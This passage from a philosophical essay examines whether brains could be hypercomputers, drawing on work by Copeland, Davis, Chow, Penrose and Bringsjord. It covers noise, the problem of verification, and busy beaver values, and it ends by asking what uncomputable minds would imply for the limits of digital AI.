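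Copeland could respond that we should idealise the brain's precision, just as we idealise a computer's memory. He does complain that it is unfair to limit an analogue machine's precision while allowing a Turing machine strings of any length. The complaint is fair in pure mathematics, but the two idealisations differ when we ask what an actual brain does. Extra tape is more of something the computer already has, and the computer's program determines how it would use that tape. Storing a hundred answers takes a hundred squares of tape, but storing them in one synapse requires a precision of about one part in 10³⁰. If noise swamps everything after the 33rd digit, nothing about the synapse determines what its 34th digit would be in an idealised brain, so we could imagine digits that encode the halting function or, equally well, digits that don't.

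Several theorems support Chalmers's side. Siegelmann's *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* reports a result by Wolfgang Maass and Sontag himself that a neural network with noise resembling a bell curve can recognise only patterns that depend on a fixed number of the most recent symbols, which makes it far weaker than a Turing machine. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, over which noise eventually erases every memory, so it doesn't rule out a noisy brain remembering things for a lifetime.

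*Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) considers systems whose long-run statistics are uncomputable without noise, and proves that adding noise makes them computable. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) proposes that a physical system with bounded memory shows no uncomputable behaviour, even in infinite time. Memory here means the amount of information a system can carry from one moment to the next. According to *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015), memory under bell-curve noise grows only with the logarithm of the precision, which is also why 10¹⁰ distinguishable levels gave us only 33 binary digits. The general principle is a postulate, but *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that it has been proved for several classes of system and noise.

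### What randomness adds

Noise might seem to help Copeland in another way, because a brain that contained a source of true randomness could produce an uncomputable sequence. In *Physical Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir cite Alonzo Church's observation that no Turing machine can calculate every digit of a random sequence.

A Turing machine that could also flip a fair coin still couldn't solve the halting problem. Suppose it answered every halting question correctly with a probability of at least two-thirds. An ordinary Turing machine could then simulate it on all possible sequences of coin flips, shortest first, and add up the probability of each answer. Eventually the total for one answer would pass one-half, and that answer would be correct. The ordinary Turing machine would have computed the halting function, which is impossible.

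This argument requires the Turing machine to know the coin's bias. Siegelmann shows that a network with fractional weights can exceed Turing machines if its coin lands heads with a suitable uncomputable probability. But this probability is a real-valued weight in another form, so Davis's objection applies to it too. Estimating the probability to 33 binary digits would also take roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ flips, or about 600 million years at a thousand flips a second.

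### What physics leaves open

None of this proves that physics rules out hypercomputation. Borsten and Kim point out that the answer can differ from one physical theory to another. In a Newtonian world with endlessly divisible matter, for instance, a machine could build a smaller and faster copy of itself, which could build another, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. In our world, matter is made of atoms, so the copies could not keep shrinking.

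Copeland and Shagrir argue that Gandy's theorem about discrete, deterministic machines assumes that each state follows from the state immediately before it, in addition to limiting the size of parts and the speed of signals. Their best counterexample is a pair of ordinary computers in an unusual spacetime that Einstein's equations permit. The first computer travels forever along a path that lies entirely in the past of an event that the second reaches within, say, a minute. The first simulates a Turing machine and sends a signal if that machine halts. If no signal has arrived when the minute is up, the second prints 0. This final state doesn't follow from the first computer's last state, because the first computer has no last state. The example leaves open whether such a spacetime exists and whether a computer could survive in it. Borsten and Kim's work on quantum effects suggests that the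 scheme would fail.

In an unpublished 1993 manuscript, Gandy claimed that no one could design an analogue machine to answer all halting questions up to some number unless they already knew a limit on how long the halting computations take. Anyone who knew that limit wouldn't need the machine, since they could run each computation for that long and see whether it stopped. The physicist Tien Kieu replied that his proposed quantum computer would produce the limit as an output, with a small chance of error. Other researchers have criticised his proposal in detail, and Copeland and Shagrir regard the general question as open.

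Some familiar equations also have uncomputable solutions. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave can start from computable data and develop into one that is not computable. This is possible because a wave's height can be computable everywhere while its slope at some point is not, and when waves converge, the later height depends on the earlier slope. To exploit this, someone would have to shape the starting wave with infinitely fine ripples. Physicists have also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every material of a certain idealised kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. This "spectral gap" result concerns infinitely large materials, but one can in principle calculate the energy levels of any finite sample in these models.

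Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, says most criticisms of proposed hypercomputers are either that the model contains an infinity or that nobody can say how to harness the physical effect. Both criticisms apply to the brain. Neural tissue contains no endless path through spacetime, no infinitely fine ripples and no infinite lattice of atoms, and nobody has described another process in it that would serve the same purpose. If we treat the brain as discrete and deterministic, it easily meets Gandy's two physical conditions, since nerve signals travel far more slowly than light.

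This is the right kind of reason for doubt, because it comes from physics and biology. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) also notes that no one has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically realisable, but it wrongly attributes this to the Church-Turing thesis, which is about clerks, not physical devices.

### The problem of verification

Even if a hypercomputer existed, it would be hard to recognise. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis (2006) imagines engineers unveiling the first one and guaranteeing that it will print an uncomputable infinite sequence of numbers. However long the audience watches, it will see only finitely many numbers, and any finite run of numbers begins infinitely many computable sequences and infinitely many uncomputable ones.

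In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004), Davis accepts that an unknown physical process might compute the uncomputable, but he puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who says that one does. He adds that a hypercomputer would be less useful because it would be hard to verify.

The mathematician Timothy Chow liked Davis's argument but worried that it proved too much. Chow (2004) observes in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* that, by the same reasoning, we could never know that an ordinary computer multiplies, since its finitely many outputs also fit functions that agree with multiplication so far and then differ from it in some uncomputable way. Finite data are compatible with infinitely many laws in every science, and scientists still have good reasons to prefer some laws to others. So having only finitely many outputs cannot be an objection specific to hypercomputation.

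The halting function poses a special problem because we can't check enough of its values. If a box prints 0, meaning that a program never stops, running the program will never confirm it. We need a proof, and no system of proof that a computer could use covers every case. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, conclude that tests could expose a false hypercomputer but never verify a real one. They suggest giving the box questions whose answers humans have already proved. If it answered them all correctly, and took no longer on those with long proofs than on those with short ones, it would at least behave unlike any proof-searching program we know.

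That would be impressive, but it would mainly be evidence of speed. If we can check an answer by running a program or finding a formal proof, a Turing machine could have found it the same way. So the answers that only a hypercomputer could supply are the ones we couldn't check. Chow gives the example of a program that searches for a contradiction in a strong version of set theory. If the box's answer is that the search will never halt, we might take this as new evidence that the theory is consistent or, if we already believed that, as evidence that the box works, but it is hard to see how it could be both.

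Support would therefore have to come from a theory of how the box works. In *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Ord (2004) imagines a machine whose answers people have used and checked for a thousand years without finding an error. The physics that explains how it works has gone unchanged for just as long. Refusing to believe the machine's next answer would seem unreasonable. We already trust ordinary computers because of similar theories, without testing a processor on every pair of numbers it might multiply.

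Chow answers in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that we trust a physical theory only within the range where we can test it. A computer that works at 0, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius will probably work at 30, but it may not work at 120. A theory on which a box solves the halting problem would almost certainly involve some infinity, such as unlimited precision or endless running time, so it would have to hold beyond any range we could test. Chow admits that he hasn't made this distinction precise. The distinction also shouldn't rule out indirect evidence altogether, because we can place some trust in a theory beyond its tested range if it is simple, has passed many severe tests and has no serious rival. But this support weakens as the claim goes further beyond the tests.

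Ord's scenario shows that we could in principle have good reason to believe that something is a hypercomputer, and how much evidence we would need. To believe this of a brain, we would need a well-tested theory, and nobody has one. The theory would have to imply that neurons store and use ever finer differences, or exploit some other unlimited resource, and that those differences encode a particular uncomputable function.

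## Do human abilities show that minds outrun digital machines?

Copeland claims only that the brain might be a hypercomputer. Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, and Bringsjord have each argued that human reasoning exceeds what any Turing machine can do. Both argue from what people can do, especially in mathematics, so neither has to first find an oracle in the brain.

### Penrose and the hierarchy of oracle machines

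Penrose's argument adapts the diagonal argument for the halting function. Suppose mathematicians follow some procedure *A* to find out which Turing machines never halt, and that a Turing machine could carry out *A*. Given a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*), *A* halts only if it has established that machine *x* never halts on input *y*. Suppose also that *A* is sound, meaning it makes no mistakes.

Running *A* on (*x*, *x*) is a computation with a single input, so some Turing machine, number *k*, does this. If machine *k* halted when given its own number, *A* would have established that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So machine *k* never halts on *k*, and *A* can never establish this. But we have established it by relying on the soundness of *A*. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not ascertain truths by any algorithm that they could know to be sound.

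Copeland objects that Penrose's argument excludes far more than Turing machines. A first-order O-machine has an oracle that returns values of the halting function, a second-order machine has an oracle for the halting problem of first-order machines, and so on. No machine can solve the halting problem for machines of its own order, and Penrose's argument relies only on this limit. If the argument shows that mathematicians use no knowably sound procedure that a Turing machine could carry out, it shows the same for O-machines of every order.

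Penrose himself conceded in the same book that his arguments apply to oracle machines "almost without change". He called the result "rather alarming" and said he would not blame readers who lost faith in the argument at that point. He responded that human insight need not be able to solve every instance of the halting problem, and that the physics of the mind might lead to something that isn't equivalent to any particular oracle machine and is "just different".

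He didn't explain what that would be, so Copeland supplies an interpretation. Logicians have known since 1957 that some problems are too hard for any Turing machine yet easier than the halting problem. An O-machine with an oracle for one of these intermediate problems still couldn't compute the halting function, and the mathematical mind might have this kind of power. The idea is coherent, but it doesn't save Penrose's position. No machine with a given intermediate oracle can solve the halting problem for all machines with that oracle, so his argument excludes these machines too. It is then unclear what knowably sound procedure mathematicians could be using.

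Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, reports that Penrose returned to the problem in 1996 and accepted that the theory he was looking for must lie beyond oracle machines too. He described understanding as "something very mysterious". The philosopher John Lucas, who had put forward a Gödelian argument earlier, could welcome that result because he thought no scientific inquiry could exhaust the mind, but Penrose wanted a science of the mind.

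The trouble seems to come from the words "knowably sound" and to have little to do with Turing machines. For any procedure, someone who knows that it is sound can draw a conclusion that the procedure can't reach. A Turing machine can do this too. If we give it *A* and the statement that *A* is sound, it can derive that machine *k* never halts on *k*. So mathematicians might be following a Turing-computable procedure whose soundness they can't know.

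Copeland quotes Gödel as allowing that there may be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition, and that people might even discover it empirically, although nobody could prove the equivalence. To conclude that the mind is not a machine, Gödel added the optimistic premise that the human mind can in principle settle every mathematical question. Penrose gave up this premise in his 1994 response, where he allowed that we may be unable to settle some halting questions.

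Copeland finds another reply in Turing's letters and papers: when mathematicians learn a new method of proof, they in effect change from one Turing machine into another. The Gödelian argument would then show that no single machine in the series is the whole mind, but the mind would still be some Turing machine at every stage. Gödel remarked that if the plan governing such a series were mechanical, one machine could do everything the series does. Copeland guesses that Turing would have attributed any uncomputability in the series to randomness. But, as with the coin-flipping machine, randomness alone would not help anyone solve the halting problem.

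### The modal argument

Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004) argue from what is possible, and their argument doesn't depend on what any mathematician has actually done. A reviewer condensed *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* into three statements:

1. No Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem for a particular universal Turing machine.
2. A person could possibly solve it, because we can imagine someone carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time.
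3. So people have more computational power than Turing machines.

We can imagine a Turing machine that speeds up in the same way. When the halting function's value is 0, neither this machine nor a person following its program ever reaches a last step. The person could look at the answer square afterwards and announce the result, but that adds a step after infinitely many others. We could add the same step to the machine by connecting it to a second computer with a clock.

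Bringsjord and Arkoudas could reply that a Turing machine is an abstract object defined by its program, so anything with this extra step would no longer be a Turing machine, whereas an accelerated person would still be a person. That is a real difference, but a laptop is like the person in this respect. It is a physical object that runs programs, and it would still be the same laptop if it could somehow speed up without limit. So the argument may show that people are not abstract Turing machines, but it doesn't show that they differ from physical digital computers.

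The inference from a possible ability to an actual one is also doubtful. Someone who has never studied Finnish could have been fluent in it, but isn't. Similarly, what an imaginary person might do in two moments doesn't tell us what real brains compute. The reviewer also seemed unconvinced by the argument.

### The busy beaver argument

Bringsjord and seven co-authors offered a more concrete argument in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2006). It uses the busy beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Some Turing machines that have *n* working states and use only the symbols 0 and 1 never halt when started on a tape full of 0s. Among those that do halt, Σ(*n*) is the largest number of 1s that any machine leaves on the tape, and *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any machine takes.

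For one to five states, the values of Σ are 1, 4, 6, 13 and 4,098. No Turing machine computes either function for every *n*. If one could compute *S*, we could tell whether any *n*-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, since a machine still running after that would never halt.

Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, presents the argument as a conflict between two claims. The first is that if the human mind can compute Σ(*n*), it can eventually compute Σ(*n* + 1). The second is a version of computationalism in which every person is a Turing machine whose complexity, measured by its states and transitions, is at most some fixed number *k*. Since we know Σ(1), the first claim implies that people can eventually compute every value of Σ. But there are only finitely many Turing machines with complexity up to *k*, and no finite collection of Turing machines can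 compute every value. The limit *k* also rules out Turing's reply that people become different machines as they learn, because the machines would have to grow more complex without end.

Bringsjord and his co-authors intended *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* to be "formidable, not conclusive". Its weak point is the premise that people can always get from one value of Σ to the next. Together with the value of Σ(1), this premise already implies that people can compute Σ, an uncomputable function, so it needs strong independent support.

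The proof of the fifth busy beaver value doesn't show that human minds outrun digital machines. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that *S*(5) is 47,176,870, the first new busy beaver value in more than forty years. Their proof, written in the proof-checking system Coq, determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. A Turing machine can carry out every step of that proof, and a program that tried all possible Coq proofs in turn would eventually have found it without human help.

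Hertel had earlier presented partial progress on Σ(5) as evidence that minds hypercompute. Standard methods had left 1,676,482 five-state machines undecided, and he showed that 1,468,620 of them never halt. He used automated proofs by induction, so the result is weak evidence for an ability that computers lack.

Nobody knows the sixth value. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the discovery of a six-state machine called Antihydra in 2024 showed that finding the value requires solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture. Such problems concern what happens in the long run when we repeat a simple arithmetical rule. Hertel gives an example from a five-state machine. Start with 2. If the number is even, halve it, multiply by 3 and add 4; if it is odd, subtract 1, halve the result, multiply by 3 and add 2. The sequence begins 2, 7, 11, 17, 26, 43. Proving anything about how such sequences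 continue is generally very hard.

The sixth value is also enormous. Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025) reports that even a lower bound from 2022 has more digits than there are atoms in the universe. In practice, finding the value would mean identifying the machine that produces it.

Larger machines pose a deeper obstacle. Mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics from the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF. One can build a Turing machine that searches through every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but ZF can't prove that, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. ZF therefore can't settle the busy beaver value for machines of that size or larger.

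According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it in October 2026. The first, found in 2016, had 7,910 states, and by August 2025 the record was 432. ZF can prove the first five values, so the first value it can't prove is somewhere from the 6th to the 215th. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is no later than the 20th.

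People who could always find the next value would therefore have to keep adopting stronger axioms, because any axioms that a program can list will likewise fail to settle some later value. They would also have to avoid false axioms that led to wrong values. The idea that mathematicians could do this for ever is Gödel's optimistic premise again, applied to a single function, and five known values are very little evidence for it.

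### What digital machines have achieved

Bringsjord (2009), in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, adds what he calls empirical evidence. Descartes predicted that no machine would use language as people do or act sensibly in all the situations of life, and Bringsjord considered it a brute fact that this prediction still held. He also pointed out that people reason about uncomputable functions, using formal schemes that cannot be directly expressed in any language used by Turing machines. He returned to the subject more recently in *Hypercomputation*, a podcast episode on why machines may never think like humans.

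Reasoning about a function doesn't require computing it. The proof that no Turing machine computes the halting function takes a paragraph, and a digital computer can check it. Mathematicians describe infinite objects in finite texts, which programs can also manipulate. As for Descartes, a long failure to build a machine that does something may show only that the task is difficult.

Machines have also become much better since 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, discusses 372 AI-generated mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. One result is a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual fast algorithm takes time proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* data points, and the new one reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but he credits the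 papers with "clever new ideas".

Another result comes from the busy beaver researchers. theHigherGeometer (2026), quoting their newsletter, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra devised an argument that one can reproduce a set theory called New Foundations inside a related theory, which nobody had shown before. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then turned the argument into a computer-checked proof. AI has also helped with proofs about whether particular machines halt, the kind of question in Penrose's argument. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(2,5)* records that in April 2026 contributors used AI tools to turn an existing informal solution for two machines into computer-checked proofs.

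These systems run on digital hardware, so a Turing machine given the same random numbers could do everything they did. A computable process can therefore come up with new mathematical ideas. The systems learned from human writing, so a defender of uncomputable minds might answer that they borrowed human insight. But that writing was finite, and a computable process then produced ideas it didn't contain.

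None of this rules out hypercomputation in the brain. Davis's point about finite evidence applies here too, because any finite list of theorems could have come from a Turing machine or from something stronger.

### From hypercomputing minds to limits on AI

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, written for a proposed debate with Bringsjord, observes that no argument for the uncomputability of cognition has won general acceptance in the way that the halting proof has. But suppose that such an argument succeeded. To derive a limit on AI, one would have to establish four claims:

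1. The brain uses an uncomputable process.
2. Some human ability depends on that process.
3. No digital program can match the ability.
4. No artefact of any kind can match it.

Each claim could be true while the next was false. For example, random noise in the brain might be uncomputable but contribute nothing to our ability to do mathematics. Even if an ability does depend on an uncomputable process, a program may still match it. A person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and some program contains all those answers in a table. A program also doesn't have to copy the process exactly. If a brain used infinitely precise quantities to work out where a ball would land, a program that was off by less than a millimetre could catch the ball just as well.

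The table shows only that a suitable program exists. A table with a reply to every possible 100-word message, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A practical program would have to generate its replies in a way that takes less storage.

Bringsjord is right that a machine's efficiency is "entirely irrelevant" to which functions it can compute, but efficiency matters a great deal to what AI can achieve. A brain with an oracle might settle in a second a question that would take any buildable digital computer longer than the age of the universe. That would be a serious practical limit on digital AI. To establish it, one would have to show that people have such an advantage on some task. Proving that a brain process is uncomputable wouldn't be enough, and it wouldn't be necessary either, because a computable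 process could also be too slow to simulate.

Another argument that minds exceed Turing machines relies on how the mind interacts with its surroundings. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* contrasts Turing machines, which receive one finite input and work alone, with systems that interact, run in parallel or vary continuously. But ordinary digital computers also take in new information as they run, and many run in parallel. The contrast implies a limit on digital AI only if the continuous part does something that no digital approximation can match.

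A limit on digital programs might not apply to other artefacts. Copeland suggests that if uncomputable physical processes exist, engineers may one day use them to build O-machines. If ordinary brain tissue contained such a process, we would know that matter can support it, and engineers could try to reproduce it. Wide mechanism would then be true, and AI researchers would need a new kind of hardware. In his 2009 paper, Bringsjord also allows for this, suggesting that researchers pursuing general intelligence might look for new formalisms and techniques.

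Anyone who claims that no artefact could match the mind needs a reason why engineers could never reproduce what brains do. Gödel offered one when, according to Copeland, he told the logician Hao Wang that the brain is "a computing machine connected with a spirit". But his view abandons mechanism, and even if a brain process were uncomputable, that would not support it.

So far the question has been about performance, and consciousness needs a separate argument. Searle thinks a digital computer could simulate everything the brain does and still have no mind. If he is right, digital AI could equal every human achievement without being conscious, whether or not brains hypercompute. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on an uncomputable process has to explain why that process matters, since a program could in principle produce the same behaviour over a lifetime. Extra computing power doesn't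 seem to explain it. A box that returned values of the halting function would be more powerful than any digital computer, but that would give us no reason to think it felt anything.
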